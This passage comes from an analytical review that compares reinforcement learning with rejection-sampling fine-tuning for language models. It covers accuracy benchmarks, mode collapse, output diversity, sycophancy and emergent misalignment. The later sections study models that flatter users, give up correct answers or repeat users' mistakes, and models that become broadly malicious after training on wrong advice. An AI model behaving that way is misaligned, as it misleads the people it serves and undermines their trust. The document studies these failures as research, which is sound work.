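GRPO's lead over RFT is about as large as its gain over the starting model, because RFT hardly improved accuracy. The starting model scored 67.3%, and the three RFT arms averaged 65.9%, 69.6% and 66.9%. The number of tuning runs favors RFT, which received a 27-run search over learning rates and numbers of epochs, while GRPO used a single recipe. But that recipe came from earlier work on the same task and model family, so other researchers may already have done some of its tuning.

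The search was also less informative than one would expect from 27 runs. Chaudhry chose among the configurations by their accuracy on 100 validation problems, where each score has a standard error of nearly 5 points. Most configurations scored between 60% and 67%, so much of the ranking was probably luck. The search did not vary the number of completions kept per prompt, which may matter more than the learning rate. RFT kept every correct completion, so its training data came mostly from easier problems. Hard problems account for 85% of GRPO's accuracy gain on the mixed prompts. On the 100 hard test problems, the GRPO arms scored 41–58% and the RFT arms 23–30%, compared with 29% for the starting model.

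Chaudhry acknowledges that limiting the completions per prompt might narrow the gap, and concludes only that GRPO beat this RFT recipe at this budget. That narrow conclusion is appropriate because the experiment gives strong evidence of a difference between the two procedures, but this recipe may have been a poor example of RFT.

The size of the gap also depends on how the models generate answers. The scores above come from always taking the most probable token. When answers were sampled instead, the starting model scored 42.5%, the RFT arms 51–54% and the GRPO arms 70–77%, giving GRPO a lead of 17 to 25 points. Part of any gain on this measure may come from formatting. A single control run used GRPO to reward the model just for stating a final answer, right or wrong, and sampled accuracy still rose to 60.3%. GRPO did not increase the share of problems solved within 64 attempts. On a subset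 of 100 problems, the starting model solved 98% and the GRPO models about 96%.

### The 30% that iterated RFT recovered

Chaudhry then tested whether fresher samples would help RFT. On the curated prompts, three rounds of iterated RFT averaged 70.1%, which is 3.2 points above single-round RFT and 7.7 points below GRPO. Iterating closed about 30% of the 10.9-point gap between single-round RFT and GRPO.

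The 30% figure is very uncertain. Variation between seeds alone gives a 95% range of about 15% to 45%. If testing on another machine had moved the iterated score by up to 2.3 points in either direction, the share could have been anywhere from 9% to 51%. Iterated RFT also trained for 18% more steps and on 18% more completions than the single-round version, so the improvement may not come only from fresher samples.

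The other 7.7 points are just as hard to attribute. Unlike iterated RFT, GRPO learned from wrong answers, compared completions for the same prompt, sampled anew at each of 300 steps, and used a learning rate five times as high.

### When the current model keeps writing the samples

RFT came much closer to RL in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), where the current model wrote new samples throughout training. In each iteration of RAFT, the version of RFT used, the model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 math problems and was then fine-tuned on the correct ones. RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and limit on updates to RAFT. The paper also tested Reinforce, a basic RL algorithm that makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely.

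The table shows average accuracy in percent on three math benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers per problem:

| Method | Learns from wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ scored 0.2 points below GRPO on one model and 0.8 points below it on the other, and scored above PPO on both. But the results include only one score per method and model, without the number of seeds or the spread between runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, which is near the top of the range for most RL accuracy scores, the difference between two single runs has a 95% interval of ±4.2 points. The order of the methods would then be mostly uncertain, and even GRPO's 4-point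 lead over plain RAFT on the Qwen model could be due to chance. The scores could support a claim that RAFT++ and GRPO are equivalent only with a margin of about 4 points.

Xiong and colleagues say that they tuned each method's settings, including batch size and learning rate, for best performance. They also say that RAFT used the same settings as GRPO. Either approach is more balanced than tuning only one method, though settings that suit GRPO may not suit RAFT.

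The result also depends on when training stops. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 iterations and fell behind. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a rapid loss of randomness in the model's answers, because a model trained only on its successes soon stops producing other kinds of solutions. When they relaxed the limit on how far an update could raise a token's probability, the answers stayed more varied and RAFT++ improved late in training.

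### Whether resampling explains the disagreement

GRPO led RFT by 10.9 points in one paper and by less than 1 point in the other. With the assumed 1.5-point spread, the interval for GRPO's lead over RAFT++ on the Qwen model is −4.0 to +4.4 points, which doesn't overlap with the interval of 7.5 to 14.3 points for the counting problems. Seed variance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two papers.

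Constant resampling is the obvious explanation for why RAFT came close to GRPO, and the result from Chaudhry's iterated arm also suggests this. But Xiong and colleagues did not train an arm on a fixed set of samples, so their experiment can't show that resampling was the cause.

The two papers also differ in the number of prompts. Xiong and colleagues drew theirs from about 860,000 math problems, so few of them repeated in the first few hundred iterations. Chaudhry's RFT models trained on at most 100 prompts. On the easy set, they made eight passes over 13,834 correct completions, which comes to about 1,100 training examples per prompt. GRPO trained on 192 completions per prompt, each used once.

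An older comparison suggests that constant resampling isn't necessary for RFT to keep up with RL. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, compared PPO with expert iteration, another name for iterated RFT. In each round, the latest model wrote 96 solutions to every training question, and they fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the correct ones. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and two sets of school math problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. With a reward for the final answer only, the accuracies were:

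| Task and starting point | Expert iteration, 7B and 13B | PPO, 7B and 13B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after supervised fine-tuning | 48%, 53% | 44%, 51% |
| GSM8K, from the pretrained model | 31%, 40% | 32%, 41% |
| SVAMP, from the pretrained model | 58%, 69% | 44%, 51% |

Expert iteration needed only two rounds in the first row and about five in the others. These are single scores too, so the GSM8K differences of 1 to 4 points could easily be noise. The SVAMP differences of 14 and 18 points are probably not noise, but they may reflect how well PPO was tuned rather than how well it can perform.

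The two methods were not matched either. In the first row, PPO continued from the fine-tuned checkpoint, while expert iteration trained the pretrained model on solutions written by that checkpoint. Expert iteration also used about ten times as many completions as PPO, although both took about a day to train. When Havrilla and colleagues cut expert iteration's samples on GSM8K from 96 to four per question, it needed about as many completions as PPO but scored a few points lower than it had with 96. PPO was therefore probably slightly ahead on that task at equal sampling.

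Comparing how much of RL's improvement each version of RFT achieved helps to separate the two explanations:

| Version of RFT | Draws of new samples | Training prompts | Share of RL's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single round, curated counting problems | 1 | 73 | None |
| Iterated, curated counting problems | 3 | 73 | 27% |
| Expert iteration, GSM8K from the pretrained model | About 5 | About 7,000 | 96–97% |
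| RAFT++, math problems | One per iteration | Up to 860,000 | 95–99% |

Expert iteration drew samples only slightly more often than Chaudhry's iterated RFT, but it came far closer to RL. It also had about a hundred times as many prompts, so the number of prompts is at least as plausible an explanation as resampling. The two may also interact, since fresh samples should matter more when a model repeats the same few problems.

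But the shares are only roughly comparable. The third row uses PPO and the other three use GRPO. The starting models also differed, scoring 3–5% on GSM8K and 13–24% on the math benchmarks, compared with 67% on the counting problems. The low scores may partly reflect trouble with the answer format, which any method can fix. The share also depends on how accuracy is measured. With sampled accuracy, which the RAFT experiments used, iterated RFT achieved 47% of GRPO's gain on the counting problems instead of 27%.

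Havrilla and colleagues explain the near-tie differently. They think neither method explores much beyond solutions the pretrained model can already write, so PPO has little chance to benefit from its more elaborate updates. The counting results fit only the first part of this explanation. GRPO found no new solvable problems in counting either, but it was much better than RFT at making rare successes reliable.

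An RFT arm that samples again at every step on the counting problems would test the resampling explanation. If it reached GRPO's 78%, resampling would be enough to explain the gap. If it stayed near 70%, the more likely cause would be learning from wrong answers or comparing completions within a group. This arm would be a simple form of RL, because fine-tuning on the current model's correct answers follows the policy gradient on average.

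This also makes the two results easier to reconcile. Chaudhry mainly compared training on old samples with training on new ones, while Xiong and colleagues used new samples for both methods and mainly varied whether the model trained on its wrong answers. Other experiments by Xiong and colleagues suggest that training on wrong answers can both help and hurt. Reinforce improved most when they dropped prompts for which every answer was wrong, as GRPO does automatically.

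### A benchmark of more than 3,500 runs

The comparisons so far used rewards for correct answers, but Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared methods on learned rewards. In more than 3,500 runs, they trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models to summarize Reddit posts and to give helpful and harmless answers. One of the methods was best-of-n cloning, a form of RFT that trains the model to imitate the best of two, four or eight candidates.

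Spangher and colleagues list best-of-n cloning among the consistently top-performing methods, along with GRPO and Reinforce. Their figures support this for summaries but not for the other task. The table shows how often a larger Gemma model preferred each method's answers to the starting model's:

| Method | Summaries | Helpful and harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n cloning | 68% | 58% |
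| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| Reinforce with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |

Each figure comes from 200 prompts. Spangher and colleagues chose that number with a calculation targeting 80% power, and it matches the number needed to distinguish a 60% win rate from 50%. That calculation applies to testing whether one trained model beats the starting model. The difference between two trained models has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so GRPO's 7-point lead over best-of-n cloning on summaries could come from the choice of prompts alone. The 10-point difference between the two methods on the other task is just over two standard errors.

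The judge adds more uncertainty because it agreed with the correct preference only about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, even a model that was better on every prompt would win only about 70% of comparisons on average, so GRPO could reach 75% only by chance. More likely, the judge makes fewer mistakes when the answers differ clearly, or it shares some preferences with the reward model used to train the winners.

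None of this covers variation between training runs. The paper mentions no seeds or repeated configurations, and gives no spread between runs. Its search tried three values for each of three settings, or 27 configurations per method and task. For the 18 methods in its results and three combinations of task and reward, that makes at most 1,458 runs. The paper doesn't explain the remaining 2,000 or so, which could include repeats. Several winning learning rates are not among the three values listed, so the search differed somewhat from its description.

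Giving each method a similar search is a strength of this benchmark, and few others have done it on this scale. But Spangher and colleagues picked the best run of each search by its reward and its overlap with human summaries, then reported that run's win rate. Reporting only the best run favors methods whose scores vary more. Each method's average and spread across its 27 configurations would be more useful for comparing methods, because they would show whether best-of-n cloning usually does as well as GRPO or had one good run.

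## Behavioural comparisons between RL and rejection sampling

The Compendium's claim is about behavior, which accuracy scores don't measure. The best-known case of narrow behavior blamed on RLHF came from a model that OpenAI had not trained with RLHF.

### Mode collapse in text-davinci-002

OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on samples that labelers rated highly, which is RFT with human ratings in place of a reward model's scores. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, described how the model kept giving the same answer where an older GPT-3 model gave many. For example, it strongly favored 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. OpenAI had said little about how it trained the model, and janus mistakenly linked this narrowing, or mode collapse, to RLHF.

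*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, compares text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and with code-davinci-002, the base model for both. The researchers measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the next token, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy is 4.6 nats if all 101 integers are equally likely, and 3.0 nats if one integer has half the probability and the others share the rest equally.

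The RLHF model did not collapse onto 97 on janus's first prompt. On another request for a random number, the base model had the lowest entropy of the three models, although text-davinci-002 seemed not to answer with a number in the range. The base model's entropy was not consistently higher across four prompts, two from janus and two imitating a programming session.

The researchers also repeated one of janus's story prompts, which tends to produce an ending where the narrator walks out of a conversation. The older GPT-3 model, which is not the base model of the other two, produced this ending in six of its first ten completions, so the ending is weak evidence that fine-tuning narrowed text-davinci-002.

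This comparison has one trained model per method, and OpenAI has not published the data, the settings or the amount of tuning behind either. The error bars in the post cover only uncertainty about the token probabilities that OpenAI's interface hides. Text-davinci-003 may have avoided 97 because of RL, different data or luck. In *Why2Speak*, one behavioral effect changed sign between seeds of the same RL recipe.

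The post also suggests that RLHF should, in theory, collapse less because it has a KL penalty and ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't. But collapsing onto one theme requires little KL divergence. If the starting model chooses a theme in one answer out of five, always choosing it gives a KL divergence of $\log 5$, or 1.6 nats. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the penalty is 0.08 points of reward. Even for a theme that appears once in a million answers, the penalty is only 0.7 points, so a modest preference for weddings in the reward model could outweigh it.

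In the comments, Gwern objected that next-token entropy is the wrong measure. In Gwern's experience, text-davinci-003 was much narrower than text-davinci-002 and kept writing rhyming, greeting-card verse whatever the request. Next-token entropy may stay high even if a model's stories all end at a wedding party, because the wording leading up to that ending can still vary.

A rough calculation supports this objection. The entropy of a whole story is the entropy of its theme plus the entropy of the wording given the theme. A 300-token story with 1 nat per token has 300 nats. If the model used to choose among five themes with equal probability and now always chooses the same one, the total falls by 1.6 nats, or about 0.5%. This drop would be barely visible on a plot of next-token entropy, but readers would notice that the theme is always the same.

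*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates these two kinds of diversity in a series of models from one controlled pipeline, and reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect token predictions and whole outputs differently. The Conjecture experiments therefore suggest that janus's number example is unreliable evidence about RLHF, but they don't show that RLHF preserves the range of a model's stories or poems. The post adds a later counterexample from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, in which the RLHF model had lower entropy and worse calibration on test questions.

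### Who wrote the highly rated samples

Text-davinci-002 was trained with RFT and shows mode collapse, but RL may still have been an indirect cause. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, said the samples that labelers rated came from "a mix of previously trained models", with few if any from base models. He did not say how OpenAI had trained those models. If some were RLHF models, text-davinci-002 could have learned mode collapse from their samples.

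An RFT model could pick up a habit from RL-trained models that wrote some of its fine-tuning samples, even if selection didn't favor that habit. Suppose RL-trained models wrote half of the samples and mentioned weddings in 60% of theirs, while the other models almost never did. If the labelers were indifferent to the subject, about 30% of the fine-tuning examples would still mention weddings. The RFT model would learn to bring them up, and someone comparing it with an RL model would wrongly conclude that RL made no difference.

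The argument against this explanation in the Conjecture post is that text-davinci-003 did not collapse on 97, so samples from RLHF models generally don't show the collapse, and something else in text-davinci-002's training must be responsible. But OpenAI released text-davinci-003 after janus's post, so that model is unlikely to have generated the samples used to train text-davinci-002. An earlier RL run could also have produced behaviours that a later one did not.

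A clean comparison with RL requires that RFT use only samples from the checkpoint where RL starts. A laboratory that has to use older samples can at least measure how common a habit is in them before and after selection. If the habit is rare in the starting model but already common in the unselected samples, the RFT model learned it by imitating their source. If it becomes common only after selection, the ratings favored it.

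### Diversity after PPO and best-of-16

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured whole outputs and included a rejection-sampling arm. They fine-tuned the open 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA to summarize Reddit posts. They compared this SFT model with best-of-16 and PPO, both of which used the same reward model. They chose 16 based on earlier work, and set PPO's KL coefficient to 0.05 based on earlier work and their own early experiments.

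To measure diversity, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. One measure counts distinct words and phrases, another measures how far apart the summaries are in meaning, and a third measures how often they contradict rather than imply each other. Among summaries of the same post, PPO's were much less diverse than the SFT model's in wording and meaning. The contradiction measure showed no meaningful difference.

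Their main comparison for a single post leaves out best-of-16, so it can't separate the effect of RL from the effect of the reward. Best-of-16 might have narrowed the summaries too. If the SFT model writes one kind of summary with probability $p$ and that kind always gets the highest reward, best-of-n returns it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $n=16$, a kind of summary that makes up 20% of the SFT model's output would rise to 97%, though a very rare kind would stay rare. Adding best-of-16 to the test would have required 256 completions per post but no training.

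A second test covers all three arms. It takes one summary per post and measures how similar the summaries of different posts are. PPO was slightly less diverse than the SFT model in wording and meaning, while best-of-16 was as diverse as the SFT model or more so. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred best-of-16's summaries to the human-written ones more often than it preferred PPO's summaries to them. PPO's loss of diversity was therefore not an inevitable result of using this reward model or of writing better summaries.

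This is some evidence against the Compendium's claim. But best-of-16 can move at most 1.8 nats from the SFT model, and PPO may have moved much further. An RFT model fine-tuned on the selected summaries might also have lost diversity.

The error bars in the diversity figures show variation between posts or between sampled outputs, not between training runs. Kirk and colleagues also trained five sizes of OPT, an older family of models, and found the same trends, which is better evidence of repeatability. If PPO's outputs were less diverse than SFT's at all five sizes and in LLaMA, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.03. That supports a difference between PPO and SFT under this recipe, but the six comparisons share code and much of their data.

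Raising the KL coefficient reduced the quality of PPO's summaries, as expected, and also reduced the diversity among summaries of the same post. A strong enough penalty would return the policy to the SFT model, with all its diversity, so the drop in diversity must reverse at some coefficient. Several runs at each coefficient would show whether the drop is real over the range tested.

Kirk and colleagues also tested instruction following, using models that the *AlpacaFarm* team had released. Here PPO beat best-of-16, whereas best-of-16 had beaten PPO on summaries. They found no meaningful differences in diversity and suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers. Another possible explanation is that *AlpacaFarm*'s SFT model was trained on answers written by text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, so the supposedly RL-free baseline may already have had an RL model's low diversity.

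### Sycophancy in Claude

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested both methods on the reward model that Anthropic used to train its Claude 2 assistant. They measured three kinds of sycophancy:

- Feedback sycophancy is praising an argument more when the user likes it.
- Answer sycophancy is changing an answer to fit the user's stated belief.
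- Mimicry sycophancy is repeating a user's mistake, such as naming the wrong poet, without correcting it.

For the best-of-n arm, "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" sampled 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, then used the reward model to pick the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32 of them. For RL, it measured sycophancy at several points during the training of Claude 2.

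Mimicry fell as best-of-n chose from more answers, but rose during RL. Answer sycophancy also fell under best-of-n, and feedback sycophancy also rose during RL. Someone who looked only at mimicry might conclude that RL creates sycophancy and rejection sampling removes it.

The design doesn't support that conclusion, because the two arms began from different models. They also differed in how far they optimized the reward (best-of-32 can move a model at most 2.5 nats), and RL trained on Anthropic's own mix of prompts. There was also only one RL run. Anthropic could remove the largest of these differences, without further training, by running best-of-n on the checkpoint where Claude 2's RL began.

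In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues measured how much sycophancy remains when a reward model selects answers without any RL. They prompted the helpful-only model to endorse misconceptions convincingly, sampled 4,096 answers to each, and chose the best. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers chosen by the Claude 2 reward model were still sycophantic. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would have left about 25%, because it found no truthful answer to choose for that share of the misconceptions. The reward model's preferences account for the other 50 points. Selection lowered sycophancy overall, so rejection sampling failed to remove the sycophancy but did not create it.

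Some sycophancy also begins before RL. Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of RL, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 open checkpoints, from base models through supervised fine-tuning and preference training to release. The tendency to give up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every later checkpoint.

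Preference training is therefore not necessary for this behavior. But the 13 checkpoints come from only five model families, and those from the same family share their history. Their supervised data could also include answers from RL-trained assistants, as *AlpacaFarm*'s did, which would again contaminate the pre-RL baseline.

### When optimizing a reward raises sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the direction of the change from the starting model's answers and their rewards. Take one prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let $g$ be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that doesn't. The exact solution of the RLHF objective reweights the starting model's answers by $w = e^{r/\beta}$. (The paper uses $\beta$ for the inverse of the KL coefficient.) The change in the rate of agreement is

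$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[g\,w]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} - \mathbb{E}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,\,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where all averages are over the starting model's answers. For best-of-n, the weight depends on an answer's rank instead of its score. If $u$ is the share of the starting model's answers whose reward is no higher, the change is

$$n\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(g,\,u^{\,n-1}\right)$$

Both methods make the model more sycophantic when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than the others. If the starting model always or never agrees on a prompt, both covariances are zero and its sycophancy on that prompt doesn't change. With a very strong KL penalty, RL increases sycophancy if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the others.

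Shapira and colleagues trace that gap in reward to the labelers. If the reward model fits their choices exactly, the average gap equals the average log-odds that they prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. Sharma and colleagues estimated that a single feature of an answer, such as matching the user's beliefs, changes its chance of being preferred by up to about 6 percentage points. A 6-point increase from an even split gives a preference of 56% to 44%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. With that gap, if the starting model agrees 20% of the time and the answers don't otherwise differ systematically, the RLHF solution with a KL coefficient of 0.05 agrees 97% of the time.

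A small bias in the labels can thus make a behaviour almost certain, but only at the exact solution, which real training doesn't reach. If the rewards for one prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, that solution is $1/(2\beta^2)$, or 200 nats, from the starting model. This is more than twice as far as either failed PPO run that Huang and colleagues reported.

The theorems describe fixed distributions, so a laboratory can apply them before any training run by sampling answers from its starting model, scoring them and calculating both covariances. Because the best-of-n result is exact, it settles one part of the dispute. A biased reward and a starting model that sometimes agrees are enough to increase sycophancy, even without RL updates.

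The same formulas also explain how mimicry could fall under best-of-n and rise under RL in Anthropic's experiments without any difference between the methods, because the covariance depends on what the starting model writes. The Claude 2 reward model scored a convincing sycophantic answer above a bare correction for 95% of misconceptions, but it usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer. Optimizing for that reward would tend to make a model more sycophantic if it starts out giving bare corrections, and less sycophantic if it starts out explaining them.

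The theorems don't imply that the two methods produce equal amounts of sycophancy. Suppose the starting model gives three kinds of answer to a prompt, with the rewards below. The last two columns show best-of-8 and the exact RLHF solution with the same KL divergence from the starting model, 0.97 nats:

| Answer | Reward | Starting model | Best-of-8 | RLHF solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 1 | 20% | 71% | 30% |
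| Ordinary correction | 0 | 78% | 14% | 32% |
| Excellent correction | 3 | 2% | 15% | 38% |

Best-of-8 is more than twice as sycophantic as the RLHF solution, although the two share a starting model, a reward and a KL divergence, and no training noise is involved. They differ because best-of-8 depends only on the fact that an excellent correction ranks above agreement, while RLHF also depends on how much higher its reward is. Matching the average reward instead of the KL divergence doesn't remove the difference, since best-of-14 has about the same average reward as the RLHF solution and agrees with the user 72% of the time. RLHF can also be the more sycophantic of the two. If the rare answers worth 3 points were the only ones that agreed with the user, RLHF would agree 38% of the time and best-of-8 would agree 15% of the time.

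The strength of optimization can also determine whether agreement rises or falls. In the same example, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.78 to 0.4 reduces agreement to 6%, below the starting 20%, because excellent corrections come to dominate. With best-of-n, agreement falls below 20% only when $n$ reaches 80. A laboratory that tests one strength for each method could therefore find that agreement rises with one and falls with the other.

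Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops the RLHF solution from agreeing more than the starting model does. Here, subtracting about 0.4 points from agreeing answers brings the RLHF solution's agreement rate back to 20% but leaves best-of-8 at 71%, because an agreeing answer still ranks above an ordinary correction. Making this change in both arms of an experiment would therefore remove the predicted rise in agreement only from the RLHF arm.

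Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous one. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, then scored them with three public reward models. Agreeing answers had a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Some of this difference may reflect style, since the instructions could also have made agreeing answers sound more encouraging. When the researchers applied best-of-$n$ to a separate SFT model, sycophancy rose with $n$ on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

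Their evidence from RL is much thinner, consisting of one public PPO checkpoint that was more sycophantic than the SFT model it came from. They chose the reward models because they were public and took little compute to run, so PPO and best-of-n may have optimized different rewards. Further PPO runs on one of the measured reward models would show how closely trained models follow the formula, and RFT runs would show what fine-tuning adds to selection. Claiming that the two add equal amounts would also require an equivalence margin.

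### Misalignment from bad advice

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment with both RL and supervised fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model to do one narrow thing badly, such as giving wrong advice on car repair, makes it malicious on unrelated questions.

For supervised fine-tuning, the team used GPT-4o to write correct and deliberately incorrect answers to 6,000 questions in each of several fields. They then trained GPT-4o on either the correct or the incorrect answers, with three seeds per model. For RL, they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded either accurate or inaccurate answers in four fields. Later RL checkpoints became incoherent, so they tested the last checkpoint that stayed below fixed limits on incoherence.

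Supervised fine-tuning on incorrect answers made models broadly misaligned, and so did many of the RL experiments that rewarded inaccuracy, so RL isn't necessary for this failure. But the supervised experiments didn't use rejection sampling, because GPT-4o was instructed to write the wrong answers and no grader selected them from a model's ordinary output. The supervised and RL experiments also used different models, so their amounts of misalignment can't be compared.

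Under RL, models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than safety-trained ones, but supervised fine-tuning showed no such pattern. Wang and colleagues suggest that the initial model matters more when it generates its own training data.

If they are right, RFT should resemble RL here, because its data also come from the starting model. A laboratory could test this by sampling o3-mini's answers to the same questions, keeping those that the inaccuracy grader scores highest, and fine-tuning o3-mini on them, with and without safety training and with several seeds each. If safety training also protects the RFT models, the protection comes from what the starting model tends to write. If it protects only the RL models, the way RL trains on those samples must matter as well.
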